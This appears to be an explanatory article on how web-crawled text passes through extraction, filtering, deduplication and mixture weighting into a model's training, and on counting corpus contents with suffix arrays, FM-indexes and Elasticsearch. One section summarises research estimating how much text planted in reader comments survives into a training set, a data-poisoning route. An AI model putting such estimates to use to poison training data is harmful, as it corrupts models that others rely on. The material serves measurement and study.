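# Inferring model behaviour from the composition of web-scraped training data

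## How web text becomes training data and model output

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, called its corpus, most of which usually comes from web pages. Anyone with access to a corpus can search it and count what it contains, and many people infer from such counts that the model will probably repeat opinions, phrases or sources that are common in the corpus. Researchers have reasoned this way about political slant, toxic language and state propaganda.

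Inferring a model's behaviour from its web data skips many steps. Developers discard most of the scraped pages, alter those they keep, repeat some of them, and then train the model on quite different material. The answer to a prompt also depends on the prompt's wording and the method of picking words. Three terms help separate these steps. *Presence* means that a text occurs in a given crawl or corpus, even if the model never trained on it. *Exposure* is the number of times the model trained on the text, after discarding and repetition. *Behaviour* is what the model writes in response to a particular prompt, which may be nothing like a text it trained on many times.

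### From web page to corpus

A web crawl is an archive of pages that a program collects automatically. The largest public one comes from the non-profit Common Crawl, whose November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. A crawl is only a sample of the web and lacks pages behind logins and many pages whose owners block the crawler. It also overlaps heavily with earlier crawls. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), 479 million of that month's 2.10 billion pages came from addresses the crawler had never visited. The rest, more than three quarters, came from addresses it had visited before, so a developer who combines several archives gathers many copies of the same page.

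The crawl stores pages as HTML, the code a browser uses to display them, so developers next have to separate the text from menus, banners and styling. The program they choose for this affects which pages end up in the corpus. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three common extraction programs on the same crawl data and put the results through the same filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, 61% survived with only one. For about 8% of the web domains in the comparison, a single program accounted for at least four fifths of the surviving pages. One of the programs also tends to delete tables. A website may therefore be missing from a corpus because of the extraction program, not because anyone judged its content unsuitable.

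Filters then remove pages by rule or by score. The rules cover features such as language, length, repetition and blocklisted addresses. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a standard set of these rules left only 13% of the data, measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model handles as single units. Score-based filters keep pages that resemble a sample of text assumed to be good, so what they keep depends heavily on the sample. Filters built on Wikipedia and on OpenWebText, another web collection, tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to the evidence reviewed in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open corpora often underrepresent African American Language, and examined 16 automated filters as a possible cause.

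Guessing what a filter removed based on its purpose is also risky. One quality filter in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) removed 45% of all sentences, yet 69% of the sentences that other methods had flagged as harmful remained. On those figures, the harmful share of the text rose by about a quarter, because the filter removed harmless sentences at a higher rate.

The most detailed public account of the whole process is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The model's data pipeline began with 104 Common Crawl archives containing 252.6 billion documents, which rule-based filters reduced to 38.8 billion. Deduplication then removed repeated text in three steps. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near copies left 9.8 billion. The last step cut long passages that recurred across documents.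 It removed 14% of the remaining text but few whole documents, leaving 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number. A press release reprinted on a thousand websites would appear a thousand times in the raw crawl and perhaps once or twice after deduplication.

To turn this pool of candidate text into a training set, the developers still had to choose the mixture weights, which set how much of each kind of text the model trains on. The OLMo 3 team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, trained many small models on different mixtures, and chose the proportions predicted to give the best test results. This greatly increased the share of science and software text. Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. The table compares the pool with the mix for each source that Ettinger and colleagues list.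 Dividing the mix figure by the pool figure gives the average number of passes through that source.

| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the training mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Web pages on mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
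| Papers in LaTeX format | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

Code makes up 1.5% of the pool and 6.9% of the mix, so estimating the model's exposure to code from the pool would understate it by a factor of more than four. The error can be larger for a single page, which may appear in training anywhere from zero to seven times.

### From corpus to assistant

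Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and it took over 90% of the compute for OLMo 3. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens.

Many developers now add midtraining, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture with a falling learning rate (each adjustment to the model gets smaller as the stage goes on). OLMo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, a large part of them synthetic (written or rewritten by language models). Synthetic text can make it harder to count how much of the training data comes from a given source. The pretraining mix contains 2.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The midtraining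 mix adds 3 billion tokens of questions and answers derived from Wikipedia, and 5.9 billion tokens of flashcards derived from Reddit. A search for exact sentences from the original pages can miss this material, even though the model has trained on the pages' content.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For OLMo 3, this meant supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to set tasks. Little of this material is ordinary web text, and it can strengthen, weaken or leave unchanged what the model learned in pretraining.

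The final stage is the prompt, which usually contains more than the user's question. The company that runs a chatbot may add its own instructions before the question, and a chatbot with a search tool also receives pages it has just retrieved, so it can quote an article that was not in its training data. Anyone testing how training data affected a model therefore has to switch the search tool off.

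### Conditional probabilities and overall shares

Even if a model's exposure were known exactly, inferring its behaviour would still be difficult, because training teaches conditional probabilities, or how likely something is given what precedes it. Where the same context continues in several ways across the corpus, a model trained on next-token prediction does best by giving each continuation a probability equal to how often it follows that context. For example, "York" is a tiny fraction of all English words but a large fraction of the words after "New". A corpus share instead averages over every context, because it is the fraction of all documents or tokens that have some property.

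In a hypothetical set of 1,000 documents on one topic, 900 are forum posts and 100 are reference pages, such as encyclopaedia entries. A certain view appears in 90 of the forum posts (10%) and 70 of the reference pages (70%), which is 16% of all the documents. If a user asks for an encyclopaedia-style paragraph on the topic, the prompt calls for reference-style text, and 70% of the reference pages express the view.

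*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives the general rule, with a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit as its illustration. The model has to infer from the context which source the text resembles, and its prediction is an average over the sources, weighted by how probable each one is. For the example above:

P(view | prompt) = P(reference | prompt) × 0.70 + P(forum | prompt) × 0.10

If the prompt leaves a 10% chance that the text is a forum post, the answer is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 64%. It is 16% only when the prompt doesn't indicate the source at all, because the weights are then 0.1 and 0.9, matching the split of 100 and 900 documents in 1,000.

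Changes in exposure can alter the view's share of the total without altering its share within reference pages. Suppose the developer drops 40% of the forum posts at random and trains on every reference page seven times. The model now trains on 540 posts and, in effect, 700 reference pages, so the view's share of the total rises from 16% to 44%, while its share within reference pages stays at 70%. Filtering out reference pages because of their content would change the 70% as well.

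Language models can respond to cues about a text's source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) generated 4,096 short texts with the address en.wikipedia.org in front and 4,096 without it, then scored them for toxic language. The address lowered the average toxicity score even for a model with ordinary pretraining, although its training data was the same in both conditions. The effect was stronger for a model trained with web addresses attached to its documents. But such cues do not always work. When the team put made-up addresses in front of test questions, the ordinary model's average score rose only from 55.7 to 55.8.

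Overall word frequency still has some effect on model output. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined the predictions of more than 1,400 saved versions of models from different points in pretraining. Early on, the predictions tracked how common each word was in the corpus. Later they tracked how often it followed the word before it, and later still how often it followed longer sequences. The shift away from plain frequency went further in larger models. These frequencies, together with a measure of how close a word's meaning was to its context, explained up to 98% of the variation in the predicted probabilities. That figure is for single words in ordinary sentences, which are quite different from opinions in a chatbot's answers.

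Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, likewise treat overall word frequencies as a rough proxy for the conditional patterns that a model learns. They trained models from scratch on different corpora and found, across ten tests, that models were more accurate on a test when the word frequencies in their training corpus were closer to those in the test.

At each point in an answer, the model supplies a list of probabilities, and software picks a token from the list. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, a view with a 70% probability appears in about 70% of answers. Many systems first adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.7, the value in the toxicity experiment above, 70% against 30% becomes 77% against 23%. If the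 software always picks the most likely token, the view appears in every answer when its probability is 70% and in none when its probability is 10%, as with the forum-style prompt.

So a view that makes up 16% of the corpus might appear in none of a model's answers or in all of them, even if nothing went wrong in training. This example is simplified, since it treats the view as one choice and a real answer involves hundreds. Only measurement can show how far a view's share of the answers differs from its share of the corpus in actual models.

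### Models with published data

To check any of this directly, a researcher needs both the model and its corpus. Open-data models, whose developers publish the training text, supply most of the evidence on the subject. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used three families that recur throughout this literature:

- **OLMo**, from Ai2, whose corpus is Dolma. OLMo 3 trained on the third version of Dolma and then on a midtraining mix called Dolmino.
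- **Pythia**, from the research group EleutherAI, whose corpus is the Pile.
- **Falcon**, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, whose corpus is RefinedWeb.

Ceron and colleagues chose these three model families because their corpora do not overlap, whereas OLMo 3 and another open model, SmolLM3, share seven datasets. If the same pattern appears in all three families, a single shared dataset cannot be the cause. Far fewer models are suitable for studying later training stages, and of the three, only OLMo 3 had post-training data they could examine.

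Pythia is also limited by its age. It dates from 2023, and as Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* notes, its largest version scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a successor with a similar purpose. It includes five small base models, their training data and 1,707 versions saved during training. The largest model has 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so studying it takes little computing power, but it is far smaller than the systems most people use.

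The makers of those systems disclose much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' transparency out of 100 and found that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, but a middle group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 36. The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index's criteria and list of companies also changed.

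European law requires a public summary of each general-purpose model's training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the summary must list the top 10% of the domains that a provider scraped, with a lower threshold for small companies. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for these summaries when enforcement began in August 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers said that they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but did not say which version, so outsiders could not look up which pages had been available to those providers.

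## Deciding what is claimed and which version of the corpus can show it

Suppose a regional newspaper has repeatedly called a local dam unsafe, and a researcher finds its articles in a public web crawl. The researcher might then make any of five claims about a chatbot, each needing different evidence.

| Claim | In the example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The text is in a crawl | The archive holds the newspaper's articles | A search of the archive |
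| 2. The text is in the training set | The developer trained the model on the articles | A search of the final data for every stage of training |
| 3. The model learned from the text | The model retained something from the articles | Output that reproduces details found only there, or higher probabilities for the articles than for similar text outside the training set |
| 4. The model expresses it to users | The chatbot tells people that the dam is unsafe | Many answers from the product itself, to questions people would plausibly ask |
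| 5. The model would behave differently without the text | Without the articles, the chatbot would call the dam unsafe less often | Training runs that differ only in whether they include the articles |

One claim can be true without the next being true. The model may be able to reproduce the articles and also describe the dam as unsafe, yet it might give the same answer had it not been trained on them, because fifty other websites reported the same thing. A later claim can also hold when earlier ones are false. The chatbot may describe the dam as unsafe even if its developer never used the newspaper, because the training data included an engineering report or a search tool found an article.

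In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate how much text from reader comments reaches a training set, and test in a separate experiment whether such text changes a model.

### What a crawl leaves out

The first claim is the cheapest to check. Common Crawl publishes an index with one row per captured page. Each row gives the page's address, its language and the location of the stored copy. Hugging Face's *The April 2026 web, by the numbers* describes searching all 2.19 billion rows for that month in a few minutes for a few cents. The results are counts of captures, so they don't measure how many people read a site.

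Page counts in Common Crawl don't measure how much a site publishes, because the archive does not generally include whole sites, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The crawler uses a score called harmonic centrality to decide which sites to visit and how deeply. For a site x, the score is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over every other site y, where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site scores highly if many others can reach it in a few clicks. According to *ClueWeb22* (2022), the crawler has also been limited to 25 million addresses per domain and 150,000 per host since the summer of 2021. A host is a single server name, such as news.example.com, and one domain can have many.

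Ostendorff (2026) measured what this leaves out in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*. For each of 5.65 million hosts in a crawl from early 2024, he compared the addresses Common Crawl knew about with the pages it fetched. The crawler had fetched almost all the known pages on most hosts, but he estimates that it missed 58 million known pages that would have passed a strict quality filter. Half of these were on hosts where it had fetched less than 20% of the known pages. The missing pages came disproportionately from scholarly repositories and from national and regional news publishers. The .uk domain accounted for 23% of them but only 6.1% of hosts. The estimate assumes that the unfetched pages on a host resemble the fetched ones, which nobody has checked. Even so, two newspapers that publish the same number of articles could have very different counts in the same crawl.

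A site's absence from one Common Crawl archive is weak evidence that it is absent from the others. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) fits a statistical model to the overlaps between archives from 2020 to 2025. In the best fit, about 40% of the domains available to the crawler appear in every archive, while the rest appear intermittently. OLMo 3's developers combined 104 archives, so a researcher who searched only one could easily miss a site the developers used.

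The crawler also misses some of what a reader sees on the page. Common Crawl stores the code that a server first sends but does not run JavaScript, so it misses any text that JavaScript programs fetch after the page loads in a browser. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found that 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. Common Crawl also cuts off the ends of pages that exceed a size limit, which rose from 1 to 5 mebibytes in March 2025.

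The same practice can capture text that most readers cannot see. Some news sites send the whole article to every visitor and then use JavaScript to hide it from non-subscribers. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl therefore holds millions of articles from publications such as The Economist and The New York Times, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, rejected the article's accusations in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), writing that the crawler does not log in to websites or go behind paywalls. Both accounts can be true, since the server sends the disputed text to everyone. A paywall is therefore weak evidence that an article is missing from the crawl, unless the server withholds the text.

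An empty search result is weak evidence too. According to the same extract, searching the index for nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 through 2022 returned "no captures". Skrenta explained that such a result reflects how Common Crawl builds its indices, not what it stores. The organisation cannot edit archives it has already published, so when a publisher asks for removal, it hides the addresses in its public search tools and filters them out of later crawls. To show that a site is absent, a researcher has to search the archive files directly.

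### Which sites block crawlers

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl says it obeys these files. If sites that publish certain views block crawlers more often than other sites do, the mix of views in later crawls will change even if nobody writes anything different.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, tested for such a difference. In September 2025 they tried to fetch the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites, and they took older versions of the files from Common Crawl. They found that 9.5% of the sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 10.6% blocked GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

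Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured political leaning in two ways. For 15,200 domains, they used an existing score based on half a million Twitter accounts that other researchers had matched to US voter registrations. The score is -1 if only Democrats shared links to the domain, 1 if only Republicans did, and 0 if both did so equally. They called a domain balanced if its score was between -0.5 and 0.5. They also used ratings of 3,668 news outlets by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table shows the percentage of each group that blocked GPTBot.

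| Leaning | Domains, by who shares them | News outlets, by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 7.3% | 19.6% |
| Balanced or neutral | 18.5% | 58.0% |
| Right | 7.0% | 4.1% |

On both measures, sites in the middle blocked the crawler most. The difference between left and right is close to zero for the wider set of domains but large for news outlets, so anyone who cites the study as evidence that crawls lean towards one side should say which set of sites they mean. The difference between balanced and partisan domains is recent. In September 2022, before the boom in chatbots, 2.6% of balanced domains and 3.0% of partisan ones blocked Common Crawl.

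Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then looked for a matching change in FineWeb, a filtered English corpus made from Common Crawl. The share of tokens from partisan domains rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, a relative increase of 12%. Blocking could plausibly produce a rise of about that size, though they do not claim that it did. If blocking had removed 18.5% of the balanced text and 7% of the partisan text, a partisan share of 27.7% would have become 30.4%. This rough calculation treats the shares as fractions of the text from rated domains. It also assumes that blocking sites have as much text as other sites of their kind, and that as many sites block Common Crawl as block GPTBot. A change in how much each site publishes could have had the same effect. In their discussion, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give much larger increases, of 54.6% for left-leaning domains and 43.5% for right-leaning ones,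 but these figures do not appear in their results.

News outlets rated high for factual reporting also blocked GPTBot more often than those rated low (55.4% versus 3.7%). However, the share of FineWeb's tokens that passed the threshold for educational text rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then, so web corpora are not necessarily getting worse in general.

Blocking also doesn't remove what a crawler has already collected. In FineWeb's educational subset, over 20% of the tokens Common Crawl gathered before 2024 came from domains that had blocked its crawler by August 2025. And a site can block Common Crawl but admit a particular developer's crawlers. The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde blocked other crawlers but allowed OpenAI's because of licensing agreements. A current robots.txt file is therefore poor evidence of what is in a model's training set.

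### Estimating how much text survives

When a researcher knows that a text is in a crawl but cannot search the training set, the next best thing is to estimate how often such text survives processing. Graf and colleagues did this for reader comments. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

To estimate the first, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found comments on 3.4%. For the other two, they worked on stored copies of the pages, so no real website was affected. They replaced existing comments with short test passages, extracted the text with the program used for OLMo 3, and applied filters from the same pipeline. The table shows what happens to 100,000 crawled pages at each of these steps.

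| Step | Share remaining after the step | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | – | 100,000 |
| Page has reader comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The last three steps together keep 5.5% of the pages, so the whole calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2%.

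The estimate assumes a hypothetical text that appears on every page with comments. An estimate for a real text would use the share of crawled pages that carry it instead of the 3.4%. If a slogan appeared in the comments on 1,000 crawled pages, we would expect about 40 of those pages to reach the filtered set with the slogan intact. The rates come from a single pipeline, and a commercial developer's crawler and filters may produce quite different rates.

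Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in OLMo 3's pool of candidate text, and conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. But counting documents overstates how much text short passages contribute. The test passages averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, whereas the average document from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks has about 550 tokens. If both percentages were shares of the same pool, the passages would appear in about twice as many documents as Wikipedia has but contain less than a fifth as many tokens.

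The percentages have different bases, which distorts the comparison the other way. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which the filters discard, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents that remained. If pages with comments survived filtering about as often as other pages, the passages would be in around 2.4% of the remaining documents and would contain about three times as many tokens as Wikipedia. This correction is only approximate because Graf and colleagues do not give a survival rate for all pages, but it is large enough to reverse the answer. Corpus shares should be compared in the same unit and at the same stage of processing.

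### Whose text the filters keep

An average survival rate can also hide large differences between groups of writers. An early example is C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl whose makers dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. This rule removes hostile pages, but it can also remove pages where people discuss their own sexuality or report abuse. Dodge and colleagues audited C4 in 2021 and, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti summarise it, found that filtering disproportionately excluded text from and about minorities. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues used website owners' descriptions of themselves to help show whose pages English-language filters remove.

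Filters built for the same purpose can have opposite effects. Ostendorff recently ran ten automated classifiers on three million pages from 532,628 hosts. All were trained on English text, and six were meant to predict how useful a page is for pretraining. One of these, from the DCLM project, gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005. A quality classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC project favoured English hosts, by 0.49 to 0.37. These differences matter less when a developer removes non-English pages beforehand, as OLMo 3's developer did. But in a multilingual corpus, the choice between these classifiers could change which countries' newspapers remain.

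About half of the variation in scores was between hosts, and the rest was between pages on the same host. A quality filter may therefore keep most of one newspaper's pages and few of another's, so the 5.5% survival rate for pages with comments is not a reliable estimate for either.

Some classifiers respond to features unrelated to quality. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier trained to recognise text like OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, partly sorted documents by length. Dropping the longest OpenOrca examples did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the contrasting examples. A filter with this flaw could treat a newspaper's brief notices and long investigations differently, regardless of what they said about the dam.

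The most direct check is to count each group's text before and after filtering and compare the fractions kept. The filtered set alone cannot show whether a group's text is rare because its members write little online or because a filter removed it.

### Matching the count to the claim

Even without biased filters, each version of a corpus gives a different count, and each count measures something different. The raw crawl shows how widely a report about the dam spread, and the deduplicated set shows how many distinct reports exist. The weighted mixture shows how often the model was scheduled to train on each report, not counting any reworded versions added in midtraining.

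The table shows how much the choice of version matters for OLMo 3. Each figure is a share of tokens.

| Source | Filtered pool | Pretraining mixture | Midtraining mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 87% | 76% | 27% |
| Program code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 20% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 3.0%, as generated questions |

Wikipedia's share is about 70 times larger in midtraining than in pretraining, mainly because the midtraining mixture is much smaller. Combining the two stages gives a share of 0.09%, which hides how prominent Wikipedia was near the end of base-model training.

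The raw crawl is the right place to check whether a text was available to developers who used that archive. To show that a model trained on the text, a researcher needs the pretraining and midtraining mixtures, and also the post-training data if the claim is about an assistant. The filtered pool is a poor substitute because many of its pages never reach the mixture.

Even the final mixture can overstate what a model was trained on. The larger OLMo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, stopped pretraining after 5.5 trillion of the mixture's 5.93 trillion tokens. If the order was random, a document that occurs once in the mixture had about a 7% chance of being left out.

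## Counting sources, phrases and topics

After finding the right version of a corpus, a researcher must decide what to count. In the dam example, the researcher could count pages from the newspaper's website, copies of its sentences on any website, or all pages about dam safety. These counts can differ widely because other sites reprint the newspaper's articles and most of what the newspaper publishes has nothing to do with dams.

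### Counting by website

Most web corpora store each page's address, so a program can count the pages from each website by grouping them by domain. The query that Hugging Face ran on the April 2026 archive groups hosts by registered domain, so every blog on the Blogger service counts towards blogspot.com. To count a single blog's pages, a researcher has to group by host instead.

The next choice is which unit to count. Counting crawled pages, or the documents that remain after processing, gives a one-line notice the same value as a long investigation, whereas counting tokens accounts for length. Weighted token counts also include each repetition in training, so they come closest to measuring exposure.

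Suppose 2% of the pages in a corpus come from one site, and these pages are a third of the average length. The developer includes them three times in the training mixture and everything else once.

| Unit | Calculation | Site's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | – | 2% |
| Tokens | 2% × 1/3 | 0.67% |
| Weighted tokens | (3 × 0.67) / (3 × 0.67 + 99.33) | 1.97% |

The first and last figures are almost equal only because the repetition happens to make up for the shortness of the pages.

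In real corpora, the largest site by documents may not be the largest by tokens. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten large corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. In C4, nytimes.com had the most documents but patents.google.com had the most tokens, though each accounted for less than 0.05% of the total. A single document can also distort a token count. The longest document in the Pile is an encyclopaedia of 28 million tokens, about as many as 20,700 average documents in that corpus.

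Before multiplying a count by a weight, the researcher should check whether the corpus files already contain the repeats. The Pile's creators deliberately repeated some sources, and more than 60% of its documents are duplicates. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that FineWeb-2-HQ, which supplied part of the training data for the Swiss model Apertus, includes up to eight added copies of its best documents. In corpora like these, an ordinary count already includes the weighting, so multiplying would count the repeats twice.

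Altemir Mariñas and colleagues report raw counts instead of shares because earlier research suggests that memorisation depends on how often something appears in the training data. Raw counts help show whether a model could have learned a particular text, but shares are more useful for comparing corpora of different sizes.

A list of well-known sites leaves out most of the web. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl contained about 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. That is too many to rate by hand, so studies that use ratings of news outlets cover only the rated part of the corpus.

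Copying is a more serious problem, because a domain count records which site hosts a text, not who wrote it. If a news agency sends the newspaper's report on the dam to 200 other sites, the count still includes only one page for the newspaper. The same problem affects attempts to measure state media, whose articles many other sites reprint.

Looking for duplicates is one partial remedy. Elazar and colleagues computed a short fingerprint from the text of each document and grouped the documents whose fingerprints matched. About half the documents in RedPajama, a corpus built to reproduce the training data of Meta's Llama model, were duplicates. But a fingerprint changes if a single character changes, so this method misses a reprint with a new headline. A researcher has to search for an article's sentences to follow it from site to site. C4 has no exact duplicates, but it contains large groups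 of nearly identical pages that websites generated from templates, such as a phone directory with one page per number. The team found these by looking for suspiciously common document lengths.

### How phrase search works

Reading a trillion tokens for every search would take too long, and storing counts of all phrases in advance would take too much space. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, estimate that a table of every five-token sequence in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and it could not be used to count longer ones. Their search engine, infini-gram, instead uses a suffix array to count phrases of any length.

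The eight-word corpus "the dam is safe the dam is old" shows how a suffix array works. A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the text, so this text has eight suffixes. The program sorts them alphabetically and stores only the position of each one's first word. The resulting list, 6, 2, 7, 3, 8, 4, 5, 1, is the suffix array.

| Row | Starting position | Suffix | Word before it |
|---|---|---|---|
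| 1 | 6 | dam is old | the |
| 2 | 2 | dam is safe the dam is old | the |
| 3 | 7 | is old | dam |
| 4 | 3 | is safe the dam is old | dam |
| 5 | 8 | old | is |
| 6 | 4 | safe the dam is old | is |
| 7 | 5 | the dam is old | safe |
| 8 | 1 | the dam is safe the dam is old | (start) |

Every occurrence of "dam is" begins a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other, in rows 1 and 2. To count the phrase, the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it. To find each one, it looks at the middle row, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. Even with a trillion rows, each search takes only about 40 steps.

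The same rows show what follows the phrase. In this corpus, "dam is" precedes "old" once and "safe" once, so each word has a conditional probability of one half. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) gives an example from a real corpus of over a trillion tokens. The words "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occur 42 times, and the next word is always "Approach", which completes a textbook's title.

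Infini-gram needs seven bytes of storage per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. Liu and colleagues used it to index four corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens, including Dolma and the Pile. On RedPajama, counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

For an archive the size of Common Crawl, even this index is too large. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the FM-index, a compressed structure from bioinformatics. It keeps only one in every 32 entries of the suffix array. In place of the text, it stores the symbol immediately before each suffix, in the suffixes' sorted order. These symbols are a reordering of the text, and a program can rebuild the original from them. They also compress well, because sorting tends to bring identical symbols together.

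An FM-index search runs backwards from the end of the phrase. To count "dam is", the program starts with the rows that begin with "is", which are rows 3 and 4. Both have "dam" in the last column, so "dam is" occurs twice. To extend the phrase to "the dam is", the program finds the rows that begin with "dam is". No "dam" appears in the last column above row 3, so the two just found correspond to the first two rows that begin with "dam", which are rows 1 and 2. Both have "the" in the last column, so "the dam is" also occurs twice.

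The Infini-gram mini index takes up 44% as much space as the original text. By 2025 the team had indexed 83 terabytes, including every Common Crawl archive from January to July of that year, according to Liu. The smaller index is slower to search, and a search for 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds. Infini-gram mini also matches characters instead of tokens, so a search for "dam" finds "damage" and "Amsterdam" unless the researcher adds spaces around the word.

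A third kind of index, the inverted index, lists the documents in which each word occurs. Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, uses this kind of index. Elazar and colleagues used Elasticsearch for their searches, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues later applied it to 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in Apertus's training data. It can match misspelled words and search for combinations such as "dam" with either "crack" or "leak". Elasticsearch normally counts the documents that contain a phrase, whereas infini-gram counts every occurrence, so a slogan that appears five times on one page adds one to Elasticsearch's count and five to infini-gram's.

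Elasticsearch indexes often also simplify the text. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes an index of 1.5 terabytes of text in four languages. Its main version converts capitals to lower case, strips accents and drops very common English words. Elasticsearch's standard list of such words includes "not", so a search for "not safe" would also return pages that say "safe". The index keeps a less processed version for exact phrases, which is better for searches where a small word changes the meaning.

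### Three rules for exact counts

Infini-gram counts are easy to get and easy to misread. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) used the tool to count copies of sentences from novels in the training corpora of OLMo 2 and Pythia, while studying whether a model's predictions reveal what it trained on. The paper's precautions apply to almost any exact count.

For text distinctive enough to have one source, the count is a minimum. The search misses copies with a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one, or a line break in a different place, because they are different sequences of tokens. The index may also leave out part of the training data, as it does for OLMo 2, where it omits the midtraining mixture. For less distinctive text, the count can be too high. For example, some matches for "the dam is unsafe" will be about other dams.

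The second rule is to check every zero. A search can return nothing because the text is absent, but also because the index is offline or the query is badly formed. Nik Khah began each batch of searches with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and saved no results if that search returned zero. This check shows that the index works but not that it is complete. The Apertus index lacks more than two fifths of the training tokens, so a text missing from it may still have been in the training data.

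The third rule is to search for sentences, not paragraphs. Nik Khah took twelve passages from six novels and extended each from 6 to 40 words. Most counts stayed stable, but a few fell by a factor of ten or more once the passage exceeded 25 words, because the copies differed in formatting. One fell to zero within ten words, and a paragraph of 140 words typically returned zero even though the corpus held many copies of the book. Sentences of 10 to 16 words identified the book and still matched copies with small differences. For a news report, a researcher can search for several such sentences separately and check whether the counts agree.

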